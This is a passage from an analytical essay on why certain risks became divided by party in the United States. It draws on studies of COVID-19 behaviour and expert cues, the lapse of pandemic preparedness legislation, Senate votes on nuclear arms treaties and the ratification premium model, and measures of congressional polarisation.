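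Gadarian and colleagues don't describe this as cause and effect. Some people may have backed Trump because they already disliked restrictions. Party and vote also overlap so heavily that the analysis depends on a minority of people, such as Democrats who planned to vote for Trump and independents who chose between the candidates.

The paper's title emphasises Trump's supporters, but in its figures for March 2020 his opponents also stood out. Compared with people who planned to abstain or vote for a third party, those who planned to vote for the Democrat were much more likely to wash their hands more, avoid contact and avoid gatherings. Trump's supporters differed clearly from the same comparison group on only one of eight behaviours, changing travel plans. People who plan to abstain pay less attention to politics, so they aren't a neutral baseline. Even so, some of the early gap seems to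 have come from Democrats becoming unusually careful, perhaps partly because a president they distrusted was playing down the danger. That would be an out-party cue, as in the climate case but with the parties reversed.

If the division was mostly about Trump, it could have faded when he left office. The differences persisted in the last round of interviews, two months after Joe Biden's inauguration, when Trump was still the leading figure in his party.

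### Endorsements by experts and by both sides

*Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on how much support for a pandemic plan depends on who proposes it. In August 2020, the researchers surveyed 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person read one of two plans. One put public health first, with stricter rules and an 18-month lockdown, and the other put the economy first, with looser rules and a six-month lockdown. The researchers randomly attributed the plan to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or nonpartisan experts. Participants rated their support on a 7-point scale, where 0 is neutral.

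Liberals gave an average of 1.05 to plans from liberal politicians and 0.66 to the same plans from conservatives. Conservatives gave 0.93 to conservative politicians' plans and 0.66 to liberals' plans. The researchers' model puts the combined swing at 0.63 points. For people on either side, the results look like this:

| Who proposed the plan | Average support |
|---|---|
| Politicians from the person's own side | 1.00 |
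| Nonpartisan experts | 0.99 |
| Politicians from both sides together | 0.93 |
| Politicians from the other side | 0.66 |

Support fell only when the other side alone endorsed a plan. It was 1.00 when politicians from people's own side endorsed the plan and 0.93 when politicians from both sides did, a small difference that could be due to chance. Among all respondents, including centrists, support averaged 0.96 for plans from experts or from both sides, against 0.78 for plans from one side. A government seeking wide support would therefore lose little by sharing credit with its opponents.

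Cues divided people outside the United States too. The swing was largest in Sweden (1.13) and Italy (1.05), and in the United States it wasn't clearly above the average. Britain was an exception, with a swing of 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. Cues mattered more for the economic plan (0.88) than for the more popular public health plan (0.38). In a follow-up that autumn, 2,463 of the American participants judged plans for sharing vaccines with other countries, and cues from politicians divided them in the same way.

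These effects are small. The swing between liberals and conservatives accounts for roughly half of 1% of the variation in people's answers, and the benefit of expert or joint endorsement is about a fifth of a point on a 7-point scale. People's views of the plans' content made a bigger difference, since the public health plan scored 1.26 and the economic plan 0.49. The experiment also measured opinions only once, after one short text.

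The experiment can't show what happens when politicians attack the experts, as they did in the United States in 2020, because nobody in it contradicted the scientists. Participants felt warmer towards experts than towards even their own side's politicians, but Flores and colleagues warn that experts keep this advantage only while people see them as nonpartisan. Levin, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople*, found that political ideology predicted what critical care doctors believed about COVID-19 treatments, as it did for the public. The division was linked to a preference for partisan cable news and not to how much scientific research people had seen. An endorsement from experts could still reduce division, but a party could probably find doctors who support its position.

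Whether political division made people sicker is less certain than the amount of commentary suggests. A systematic review, *Polarization and health-related behaviors and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found only nine studies that met its criteria, four from the United States and five from Europe. Each collected its data at a single point in time.

### Vaccines and the World Health Organization

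COVID-19 vaccines could easily have been seen as a Republican achievement. Trump's administration ran Operation Warp Speed, which paid companies to develop and produce them unusually quickly. *Partisan Differences in Legislators' Discussion of Vaccination on Twitter* analysed 14,519 tweets that state and federal legislators sent between February and 11 December 2020. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to write about the programme's success and to use words such as "innovation" and "record time".

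Republican voters didn't keep that enthusiasm. The first doses reached the public in December 2020, a month before Biden took over, and his administration later tried to require vaccination for large groups of workers. *COVID-19 Echo Chambers* cites research finding that liberals have more positive attitudes to vaccination than conservatives and higher vaccination rates. The swine flu vaccine followed the same pattern under Obama, so part of the explanation may be a general reluctance to take a vaccine promoted by the other party's government. That can't be the whole explanation, because Republicans' doubts outlasted Biden's presidency. Warp Speed had helped to bring mRNA vaccines into use, but in August 2025, under Trump, the health department cancelled 22 projects on them at BARDA, an agency that both parties had created to prepare for the next pandemic.

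US relations with the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, began to change with the party in the White House. Trump announced in 2020 that the United States would leave, accusing the agency of deferring to China. Biden cancelled the withdrawal on his first day in office, and Trump ordered it again on his first day back, in January 2025. The required one-year notice period ended in January 2026. The United States had already joined and left climate agreements in the same way. WHO membership is the pandemic issue that comes closest to partisan capture among officeholders, although it places no burden on most voters that they would notice.

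### Why the Act lapsed

Many of the Act's provisions expired in September 2023, and Congress has since kept some of them going with short extensions. Much of the record points to causes of the lapse other than the quarrels of 2020.

PharmaVoice, a trade publication, described the arguments in the summer of 2023. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats and chaired the Senate health committee, wanted medicines developed with public money to sell in the United States at the lowest price charged in any G7 country. Republicans and drug companies objected. Bill Cassidy, the committee's senior Republican, wanted to expand a scheme that rewards companies with faster reviews of future drugs, which critics called a handout. The committee dropped both ideas, replacing Sanders's with a $3 million study of how to pay for research.

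In the House, Democrats wanted rules to prevent drug shortages. Republicans considered Food and Drug Administration matters outside the bill's purpose and refused to add them, and a bare version passed subcommittee on a party-line vote. The two parties eventually introduced separate proposals. These partisan disputes were about drug prices and regulation, on which the parties had disagreed for years. Legislators attached these subjects to the Act because it was a health bill that had to pass. None of the disputes PharmaVoice describes was over whether to have a stockpile or develop vaccines.

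The parties came close to agreement in December 2024, when negotiators put a renewal of the Act into a larger funding bill. Congress removed it, along with many other provisions, after members of Trump's transition team objected to the bill's size and scope, according to Murphy (2026) in *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*, written for the association of state health officials. She attributes the slow progress overall to the size of the Act and to other priorities, above all funding the government.

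The first two renewals of the 2006 Act were also late. Its funding authorisations ran out in 2011, about a year and a half before the first renewal, and the second came some nine months late. The Act also lost its most consistent Republican sponsor when Burr, who had worked on every version since 2005, left the Senate in January 2023. That summer, he and a former head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention argued that only a "lean" bill could pass.

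By March 2026 the delay had reached two and a half years, far longer than before. Reiling (2026), who works for a coalition that promotes global health research, partly blames the political environment after COVID-19. That is plausible, because a Republican who took the lead on anything with "pandemic" in its name would have had to explain it to voters who associated the word with lockdowns. But Congress did pass another preparedness law, the PREVENT Pandemics Act, in December 2022 as part of a large spending bill. It also kept funding several of the programmes whose authorisation had lapsed, including the grants to states and hospitals.

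Partisan disputes over health policy and the difficulty of passing large packages therefore explain most of what can be traced about why the Act lapsed. Resentment over COVID-19 probably did more by removing the urgency, since neither party's leaders seem to have suffered politically for the lapse. This is a judgement, because nobody has measured the effects separately.

In 2026 Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, took up the renewal together and asked interested groups for proposals. Murphy expected them to publish a bill that year. According to Reiling, the title is now the Protecting Americans from All Hazards Preparedness Act, which keeps the old initials but drops the word "pandemic". Andy Harris, a conservative Republican from Maryland, has called the country's budget for biological defence inadequate.

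The administration's own plans may be a harder problem for the sponsors. Its 2026 budget proposed abolishing some of the programmes the Act authorises and moving others, and an executive order shifts responsibility for preparedness from the federal government towards the states. Everyone involved still wants the country to be ready for an outbreak, but the parties could take opposite sides on who should do the preparing.

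## Party reputations and treaty votes: nuclear arms control

From the 1960s to the mid-1990s, Republican and Democratic senators voted for nuclear arms treaties in similar proportions. In 1999, only four Republicans voted for a treaty banning nuclear tests. In 2010, two-thirds of the Republicans who voted on New START opposed it, although it resembled treaties that Republican presidents had signed. Limits on warheads place no direct burden on voters, so such a burden doesn't explain the change. Political scientists have looked instead at the reputation of the president who signs the treaty. Voters have long trusted Republicans more on national security, so a Republican president can sign an arms agreement without seeming naive, while a Democrat may have to make concessions to win support for similar terms.

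### The Senate record

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) lists the Senate's votes on arms agreements since 1945. The table shows the main ones, with each party's share calculated from the senators who voted yes or no. The New START count comes from Congressional Digest's *Senate Ratifies New START Treaty* (2010) because the party shares in *The Ratification Premium* don't match it.

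| Agreement and year signed | President who signed | Senate vote | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Kennedy (D) | 80–19 | 83% | 76% | 7 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Johnson (D) | 83–15 | 88% | 80% | 8 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Nixon (R) | 88–2 | 98% | 98% | 0 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Nixon (R) | 88–2 | 96% | 100% | −4 |
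| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (D) | none | – | – | – |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Reagan (R) | 93–5 | 98% | 91% | 7 |
| START I, 1991 | G. H. W. Bush (R) | 93–6 | 98% | 88% | 10 |
| START II, 1993 | G. H. W. Bush (R) | 87–4 | 100% | 91% | 9 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Clinton (D) | 48–51 | 100% | 7% | 93 |
| Moscow Treaty (SORT), 2002 | G. W. Bush (R) | 95–0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
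| New START, 2010 | Obama (D) | 71–26 | 100% | 33% | 67 |

Each treaty that came to a vote had the support of at least 83% of Democratic senators, whoever had signed it. Republican support depended much more on which party's president had signed. It never fell below 88% for a Republican president's treaty, but for Democratic presidents' treaties it fell from 76–80% in the 1960s to 7% and 33% for later ones. The signer seems to have mattered more than the president in office. When the Senate voted in 1996 on START II, which George H. W. Bush had signed, 91% of Republicans supported it, even though Bill Clinton was president and stood to gain from its approval.

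The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would have prohibited all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty allowed. Clinton campaigned for it with present and past chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, and 32 Nobel laureates in physics had endorsed it, according to the Arms Control Association. Leaders of both parties tried to postpone the vote, probably until 2001, but failed on the day it was held (USIS Washington File, *Congressional Report, Wednesday, October 13*, 1999). The Senate rejected the treaty, the first time in the nuclear age that it had voted down an arms agreement negotiated by a president (Dannheisser, *Senate Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved*, 1999). The Democrat Robert Byrd answered "present" instead of voting yes or no, according to the official record reproduced by the Federation of American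 Scientists. The Senate had acquitted Clinton in his impeachment trial eight months earlier, so hostility to him may have added to the Republicans' objections.

A different kind of nuclear policy won support from both parties in the same decade. In November 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, proposed spending up to $400 million of the defence budget to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons. The Senate agreed by 86 votes to 8. Even if all eight opponents were Republicans, at least three-quarters of voting Republicans supported the plan. The Nunn-Lugar programme did not require the United States to give up any of its own weapons, so senators didn't have to decide whether a president was too eager to disarm.

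### Why a dove pays more

In this literature, a hawk favours military strength and a dove prefers diplomacy and lower military spending. Kreps and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain why senators trust a hawk's treaty more. A country spends a share *m* of its resources on the military, and its rival spends a share *r*. A politician's satisfaction with the result is:

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + r)

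The first part is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's share of whatever the two rivals are competing for, multiplied by *g*, the weight the politician gives that share. Hawks have a higher *g*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States spends 8% of its resources on the military and its rival spends 4%. A treaty would cut the American share to 6.5% and the rival's to 2%.

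| Satisfaction (invented numbers) | No treaty | Treaty, and the rival complies | Treaty, but the rival stays at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hawkish president, g = 0.36 | 1.160 | 1.210 | 1.158 |
| Dovish president, g = 0.25 | 1.087 | 1.126 | 1.090 |

Most senators lack the intelligence reports and technical knowledge to judge for themselves whether an arms control treaty is safe. A more hawkish president gains from the treaty only if the rival complies, so senators can infer from his signature that he expects it to. A more dovish president would sign even if he expected the rival to cheat, because he wanted to spend less on weapons anyway, so senators can't infer from his signature whether the treaty is safe.

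A dovish president can solve this problem with the help of a senator who specialises in defence. Such senators know more than their colleagues and tend to be more hawkish, so their endorsement is reassuring, but they can ask for something in return. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium, and it is usually military spending that the treaty doesn't limit.

In the model, other senators can believe a hawkish specialist's endorsement even when they know the president gave something in return for it, because the specialist would demand much more to endorse an unsafe treaty than a safe one. A modest demand is therefore evidence that the specialist thinks the treaty is safe.

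Party competition also increases what a president must offer to win senators' votes. In the model, a senator who wants to deny the president a victory behaves like a more hawkish senator without that motive, so researchers can't tell the two apart from voting records alone. As the parties move apart, a Democratic president has to offer more to get the Senate to approve smaller cuts, and has more reason to choose an executive agreement, which doesn't need the Senate's consent.

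### Two pairs of treaties

Kreps and colleagues tested the argument by comparing two Republican presidents with two Democrats who sought similar agreements. Richard Nixon's SALT I agreements of 1972 limited missile defences and froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Democrats held 55 Senate seats, but most of them wanted arms control. Nixon's aides worried about hawks on the right, though one wrote that the hawks had "nowhere else to go". The Joint Chiefs asked for a new submarine and a new bomber in return for their support, and Nixon agreed. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later said the administration had intended to go ahead with both anyway.

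Jimmy Carter had a harder time with SALT II, which set broader limits. He had promised to work towards eliminating nuclear weapons and had cancelled the B-1 bomber. In November 1978 his staff calculated that they needed to win over 20 of 24 undecided senators. Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Carter's aides then turned to Nunn, whose judgement on military matters other senators trusted. Nunn and two colleagues wanted defence spending to rise by at least 4 to 5% a year after inflation, rather than the 3% Carter had requested. Carter resisted for months, then on 12 December 1979 announced an increase of about 4%. Later that month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and he withdrew the treaty from consideration. Dan Caldwell, who wrote a book on the debate, thinks the Senate would have approved it if it had voted in mid to late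 August 1979.

The second pair of treaties is more alike in substance. George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed long-range warheads and had no inspection system of its own. John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, called it flimsy, but he and every other senator present voted for it in March 2003. Barack Obama's New START set a limit of 1,550 and included new inspections. According to Brookings, few people expected trouble in the Senate, since American military leaders, allied governments and almost every former Republican secretary of state supported the treaty.

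Obama needed nine Republican votes for New START if all 100 senators voted. Kerry postponed the vote after months of hearings. Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, argued that a president who wanted a world without nuclear weapons couldn't negotiate effectively. The White House focused on Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, and contacted him at least 30 times. When Obama submitted the treaty in May 2010, he promised $80 billion to modernise the nuclear arsenal. After Republicans gained seats in November, Kyl said he didn't think the Senate could finish the treaty that year, and a Senate staffer told Arms Control Today that "the price for New START just went up". Obama raised the total to about $85 billion over ten years. Kyl still refused to endorse the treaty, but Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican, did, and 13 Republicans voted for it.

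These cases fit the theory, but there are only two pairs, and the president's party wasn't the only difference within each. Concern about Soviet behaviour was much greater in 1979 than in 1972, and Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, before Obama's treaty. It is also hard to say how much each president conceded. Kreps and colleagues don't count Nixon's weapons as much of a concession because he wanted them. Obama also accepted that the arsenal needed modernising, so he might have spent some of his $85 billion anyway.

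Although John F. Kennedy was a Democrat, 76% of the Republicans who voted on his 1963 test ban treaty supported it. He had campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, and in 1963 he promised the Joint Chiefs a strong programme of underground tests. A Democrat with a hawkish reputation could evidently win Republican votes for arms control, at least when the parties in the Senate were closer together than they later became.

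A party can keep a reputation that no longer fits its record because voters notice a treaty more easily than the weapons a president bought to get it approved. Carter and Obama both promised more military spending than they had wanted, but their treaties still made them look like presidents who cut arms. Kreps and colleagues think this helps explain why Democrats are still seen as dovish.

### How voters judge hawks and doves

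Senators may also expect voters to trust a hawk more. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Mattes and Weeks tested whether voters do, and they summarised the main experiment in a Good Authority article, *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (2020). In spring 2017 they asked 1,200 American adults to read about an imaginary president in 2027 who faced a dispute with China in the Arctic. They randomly varied the president's party and whether he had a reputation as a hawk or a dove. Half the participants read that he withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises, and the other half that he left things as they were.

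Withdrawing troops raised disapproval by 35.4 points for a dovish president and 12 points for a hawkish one. Participants then learned how China had responded. When China took advantage of the United States, both presidents lost support, the dove much more. When China responded in a friendly way, the hawk's approval was higher than if he had done nothing, while the dove still lost support.

Participants in a survey experiment were more confident that reconciliation served the country when a hawkish president chose it, and more likely to see him as a moderate. The experiment varied party separately from reputation, so this advantage comes from a hawkish reputation and not simply from being a Republican. The experiment was about troops rather than nuclear weapons, and real voters learn about a president over years from sources that disagree, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

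The word "hawk" seems to attract some people. When YouGov asked Americans about the use of military force without any labels, 14% leaned towards using it frequently. When YouGov called that position hawkish, 20% chose it. Among men, the share rose from 13% to 25%.

Clare (2014) argues in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* that a rival government will concede more to a dove who faces a hawkish opposition, because it would rather help the dove stay in office than deal with a hawkish successor. Hawks' advantage at home therefore doesn't guarantee that they get better treaties.

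### The nuclear freeze

The largest American campaign on nuclear arms began outside both parties. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. People could understand this "freeze" without knowing how many warheads each side had. In June 1982 about a million people rallied in New York, many of them in support of it, and that autumn voters approved freeze proposals in nine of the ten states that had them on the ballot. About seven in ten Americans supported the idea in national polls, so many Republicans must have been in favour. But support fell sharply when pollsters asked people to suppose that the Soviet Union could cheat or would keep an advantage.

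The nuclear freeze movement's leading sponsors in Congress were Democrats, including Edward Markey in the House and Edward Kennedy in the Senate, although Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, joined Kennedy. In August 1982 the House voted 204 to 202 for an alternative that Ronald Reagan supported. Democrats gained 26 House seats in that year's elections, and in May 1983 the House passed a non-binding freeze resolution by 278 to 149, with support from about 84% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans. The Senate rejected the freeze that October by 58 to 40.

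Most Republicans voted for treaty limits that a Republican president had negotiated but opposed a freeze that was also a criticism of that president.

Reagan said a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage, and claimed that foreign agents had helped instigate the freeze movement. A Federal Bureau of Investigation report found that the Soviet Union did not control it. Reagan also answered the movement's demands with proposals of his own. In the spring of 1982 he proposed talks on deep cuts in long-range weapons and began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In March 1983 he announced research on missile defences, which he presented as a way to make nuclear weapons obsolete.

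Historians disagree about how much the movement influenced policy. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the peace movement, credits public pressure with pushing Reagan towards negotiation. The timing of the 1982 proposal supports his view, as does a bargain in Congress the following year. A group of Democrats including Les Aspin and Al Gore helped fund the MX, a new long-range missile, in exchange for a more flexible American position in arms talks. This reversed the ratification premium, because a hawkish president made concessions on arms control to get weapons funded.

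Paul Lettow, by contrast, argues that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before the freeze campaign. Reagan's first major arms control agreement came only in 1987, after the movement had faded and Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power. Pressure from the movement probably affected Reagan's language and the start of talks more than the treaties, which needed a willing Soviet leader.

The campaign also tied the freeze to one party. Walter Mondale, the Democratic presidential nominee, endorsed it in 1984, and Reagan won 49 states. Many things decided that election, but the result gave Democrats little reason to think a popular position on nuclear weapons would overcome their reputation for weakness on defence.

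### Popular goals and vulnerable treaties

Americans' support for a particular agreement can still weaken when officials criticise it. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) studied this in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, a survey experiment on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The 2017 treaty bans the weapons entirely for countries that join, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined. Some participants read the US government's criticisms of the treaty, and others were told what groups of people thought of it. Both increased opposition to the treaty, but official criticism had the larger effect, especially the arguments that the treaty would harm security or undermine existing institutions. Neither had much effect on how people felt about nuclear weapons themselves.

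Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023) re-examined the data in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)* to test how robust these effects were. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons replied in *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, maintaining that messages from leaders and groups can significantly reduce support for the treaty.

The experiment is better evidence about criticism than about party cues, because Democratic and Republican administrations have both opposed the ban treaty. But it suggests why broad agreement about nuclear danger does little to protect any one treaty. A politician can attack a treaty by persuading people that it is unsafe, without having to defend nuclear weapons.

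Most people pay little attention to arms control treaties. Just before the vote on New START, Pew found that a majority of Americans supported it, but 52% had heard only a little about it and 31% had heard nothing. A Republican senator could therefore oppose a popular treaty with little fear of losing votes. Few interest groups work on the issue either, and Kreps and colleagues describe those that do as mostly ideological. In Karol's account of parties, these conditions leave leaders unusually free to choose and change their positions.

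### Withdrawals since 2002

A president needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to join a treaty, but in practice can withdraw from one without a vote. George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty in June 2002 so that it could build defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea. Donald Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019, five years after the Obama administration first accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned. In 2020 he also left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory.

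Republican presidents made all three decisions, but partisanship doesn't fully account for them. Joe Biden, a Democrat, didn't rejoin the Open Skies Treaty, and many Democrats agreed that Russia had broken the INF Treaty. Biden did extend New START for five years in February 2021, which didn't require a Senate vote. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation two years later.

A Democratic president can avoid the ratification premium by not submitting an agreement to the Senate as a treaty, but the next president can then easily end it. Obama took this route with the 2015 agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme, which would have failed as a treaty because every Republican senator opposed it. Trump abandoned the agreement in 2018.

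### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded that week, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal under which both sides would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a Russian newspaper article from August, reports that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but Washington declined, saying it wanted a better agreement that included China. Six months after the expiry, there was no dialogue. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

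On 19 November 2026 Trump met Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen, with the stated goal of denuclearisation. *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) reports that their declaration repeated Reagan's sentence about nuclear war but contained no reductions or timetable for negotiations. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, and that Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals.

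If Trump signed a treaty, the Senate would probably approve it, since Democrats have supported every arms treaty that reached a vote and Republicans have nearly always supported those of their own presidents. Reaching an agreement would be harder, because China has less reason than the United States and Russia to accept limits. According to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000.

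The hawk's advantage also has an upper limit. In the model of Kreps and colleagues, the most hawkish presidents sign no treaty, because the largest cut they would accept is smaller than the smallest cut their rival demands. Abdalla (2026) reports in *Trump invokes Yalta talks as he outlines vision* that the day after the summit, Trump cast doubt on whether the United States would reduce its arsenal at all.

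## Which explanations fit all five cases

Each explanation so far fits its best example well, but it is harder to find one that also fits the other four cases. The table compares the cases on seven conditions, with two rows for pandemic preparedness because so much about it changed in 2020. The entries are judgements based on the case histories, and some are arguable.

| Case and outcome | Cost of the remedy, and who pays | Organised losers | Demands on ordinary people | Salience | Whose leaders spoke first | Champion in the other party | Fit with party ideology |
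|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone: stayed cross-partisan | Modest; chemical makers, owners of cooling equipment | Strong until 1986, then few | Small | High in the mid-1970s, low at the treaty vote | Neither party's, clearly | Yes (Reagan, Shultz) | Poor for Republicans (regulation) |
| Asteroids: stayed cross-partisan | Tiny; taxpayers | None | None | Low, with brief alarms | Democrats', narrowly | Yes (Rohrabacher) | Neutral |
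| Climate: captured | Large; fossil-fuel firms and regions, energy users | Strong and lasting | Higher energy prices, new cars and heating | Moderate, with peaks | Democrats' | Several until about 2008, few since | Poor for Republicans (taxes, regulation) |
| Pandemics before 2020: cross-partisan | Small; taxpayers | None | None | Low between outbreaks | Republicans' | Yes (Kennedy) | Good for Republicans (defence against terrorism) |
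| Pandemics since 2020: divided, mostly over restrictions | Very large; nearly everyone, unevenly | Scattered (closed businesses, protesters) | Severe | Extreme | Democrats', on the danger to health | Few | Poor for Republicans (restrictions) |
| Nuclear arms control: divided from the 1990s | Low; some contractors and laboratories | Weak | None | High in the early 1980s, low by 2010 | Both parties', depending on the president | Many until the 1990s, few since | Poor for Republicans, unless their own president signs |

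### One condition at a time

The cost of the remedy distinguishes climate change from ozone and asteroids, but it doesn't explain why arms control became partisan. Voters give up nothing under a limit on warheads, yet 93% of the Republican senators who voted on the test ban treaty in 1999 opposed it. A high cost doesn't reliably divide the parties either, since the Senate unanimously rejected the terms that became the Kyoto Protocol in 1997.

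The explanation that organised opposition makes a risk partisan does not fit ozone. Chemical companies fought regulation for about a decade without splitting the parties, and gave up once they expected to sell substitutes. Opposition seems to matter only if it lasts. Even lasting opposition isn't necessary, because arms control became partisan although few groups lobby on it.

Demands on ordinary people help explain why the dispute over COVID-19 was so bitter. Those demands can't have started the dispute, because Democrats and Republicans in Congress were already writing differently about the virus a month before the first stay-at-home order. The partisan split over climate change also began before any federal policy had required much of voters.

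Public attention doesn't explain all five cases either. Arms control had the public's attention in the 1980s, when senators of both parties approved the INF Treaty, and had largely lost it by 2010, when New START divided them. Low attention may keep an issue from becoming partisan when nobody has a reason to fight over it, as with asteroids, but it didn't do so for New START.

Which party speaks first matters less than one might expect. *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025) recounts that George Brown, a California Democrat, led the House science committee's early work on the asteroid search. Republicans took it up after him. Democrats joined the preparedness programme that George W. Bush began. Al Gore held hearings on climate change a decade before voters divided over it by party.

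Support from prominent members of the other party does not always keep an issue from becoming partisan. Republicans nominated John McCain, who had sponsored a cap-and-trade bill, and became more sceptical of climate change afterwards. Nearly every former Republican secretary of state supported New START, but most Republican senators voted against it. The leaders who won over their own party were usually presidents, such as Reagan on ozone and the Republicans who signed nuclear arms treaties.

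Ideology does not fit all five cases, because the Republican Party turned against environmental causes without changing its principles much. Pandemic preparedness suggests that ideology is a poor guide because it applies to remedies more than to dangers, and the remedy under discussion can change within weeks. ASPR's *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026), from the federal office in charge of the preparedness programme, traces the programme to the attacks of September 11 and to laws passed in 2002 and 2004, so conservatives could see it as national defence. In 2020, however, preparing for a pandemic came to mean closing businesses.

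### Two combinations that survive

No single column in the table matches the outcomes, but two combinations of conditions do.

One explanation that fits all five cases is a conflict of interests. This conflict requires a costly remedy, an organised group that would lose from it permanently, and a party whose principles give that group a respectable argument. Climate change has met all three conditions since the energy tax of 1993. Ozone met them until the companies that stood to lose from the remedy found a way to profit from it.

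The other is a contest over political standing, in which supporting a remedy means backing a particular president or admitting that the other party was right. This can happen even when no organised group stands to lose from the remedy. Arms control and COVID-19 were both exposed to it, because presidents sign treaties and are judged by how an epidemic goes. Asteroid searches and vaccine stockpiles were not, because no president had staked much on them. Reagan did sign the ozone treaty, but he belonged to the party more likely to object. Climate change has had both kinds of conflict, which may be why it is the most divisive of the five.

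These combinations have two weaknesses. Only climate change shows a full and lasting conflict of interests, so that part of the account comes close to describing a single case. Almost any quarrel can look like a contest over standing in hindsight, so that explanation can make predictions only if it specifies signs an observer could see beforehand, such as a president campaigning on the issue or a remedy that would embarrass the party with the stronger reputation on the subject.

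### Did everything polarise?

A simpler explanation is that the parties moved apart on nearly everything, including these risks. Researchers usually measure the distance with DW-NOMINATE, which compares how members of Congress vote and scores each from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Pew Research Center's *The polarization in today's Congress has roots that go back decades* (2014, updated 2022) compares the Congress of 1971–72 with that of 2021–22. The average House Democrat moved from −0.31 to −0.38 and the average House Republican from 0.25 to 0.51, so the distance between them grew from 0.56 to 0.89.

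In 1971–72, 144 House Republicans were less conservative than the most conservative Democrat, but none have been since 2002. Keith Poole, who helped develop the scores used for this comparison, wrote in 2017 that members now vote on almost every issue along one liberal–conservative line.

Votes have become more partisan since then. Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026) found that a majority of one party opposed a majority of the other on 85.3% of recorded votes in 2025. The previous record was 74.6%, in 2023. The new figure is somewhat inflated because 338 of the 577 such votes that Senate Republicans won were on Trump's nominees, and the Senate often votes twice on the same person.

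The general trend fits the timing of the arms control split and of COVID-19. But if it were the whole explanation, partisan gaps should have grown by similar amounts on most subjects, and they haven't. The table combines figures from Gallup's *Partisan Differences Growing on a Number of Issues* (2017) with later Gallup polls reported in National Review, Axios' *America's deepest partisan divides are getting deeper* (2023) and Newsmax's *Poll* (2025).

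| What Gallup asked about | Earlier gap, in points | Later gap, in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The federal government has too much power | about 0 (2003) | 50 (2023) | National Review |
| Worry about global warming | 14 (2000) | 49 (2017) | Gallup |
| Immigration should decrease | 11 (2003) | 40 (2023) | Axios |
| Same-sex marriages should be valid | 28 (2021) | 47 (2025) | Newsmax |
| Quality of American healthcare | 21 (2001) | 0 (2016) | Gallup |

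On some other questions, including the death penalty and having a baby outside marriage, Gallup found about the same gap between the parties in 2023 as in 2003, even where opinion had shifted in both parties. A steady gap can still widen later. Gallup described the gap on same-sex marriage as fairly constant in 2023, and two years later it had grown by 12 points.

Climate change stands out even in a polarised period. AI Impacts cites a 2023 Pew survey about 21 possible priorities for the president and Congress. The widest partisan gaps were on protecting the environment (47 points) and climate change (46 points), about ten points wider than any other.

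Congress has also divided along party lines more on some issues than on others. The political scientists Jochim and Jones (2013) sorted roll-call votes from 1965 to 2004 into 18 policy areas and tested whether one division, usually party, could explain the votes in each. One division was enough for labour, housing and healthcare. On agriculture, defence, trade and energy, members remained divided in several overlapping ways, so those who opposed each other on one vote might agree on the next.

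Before 1981, only about 22% of the parties' members opposed each other on the average education vote. After that, at least half of one party opposed half of the other on the average vote.

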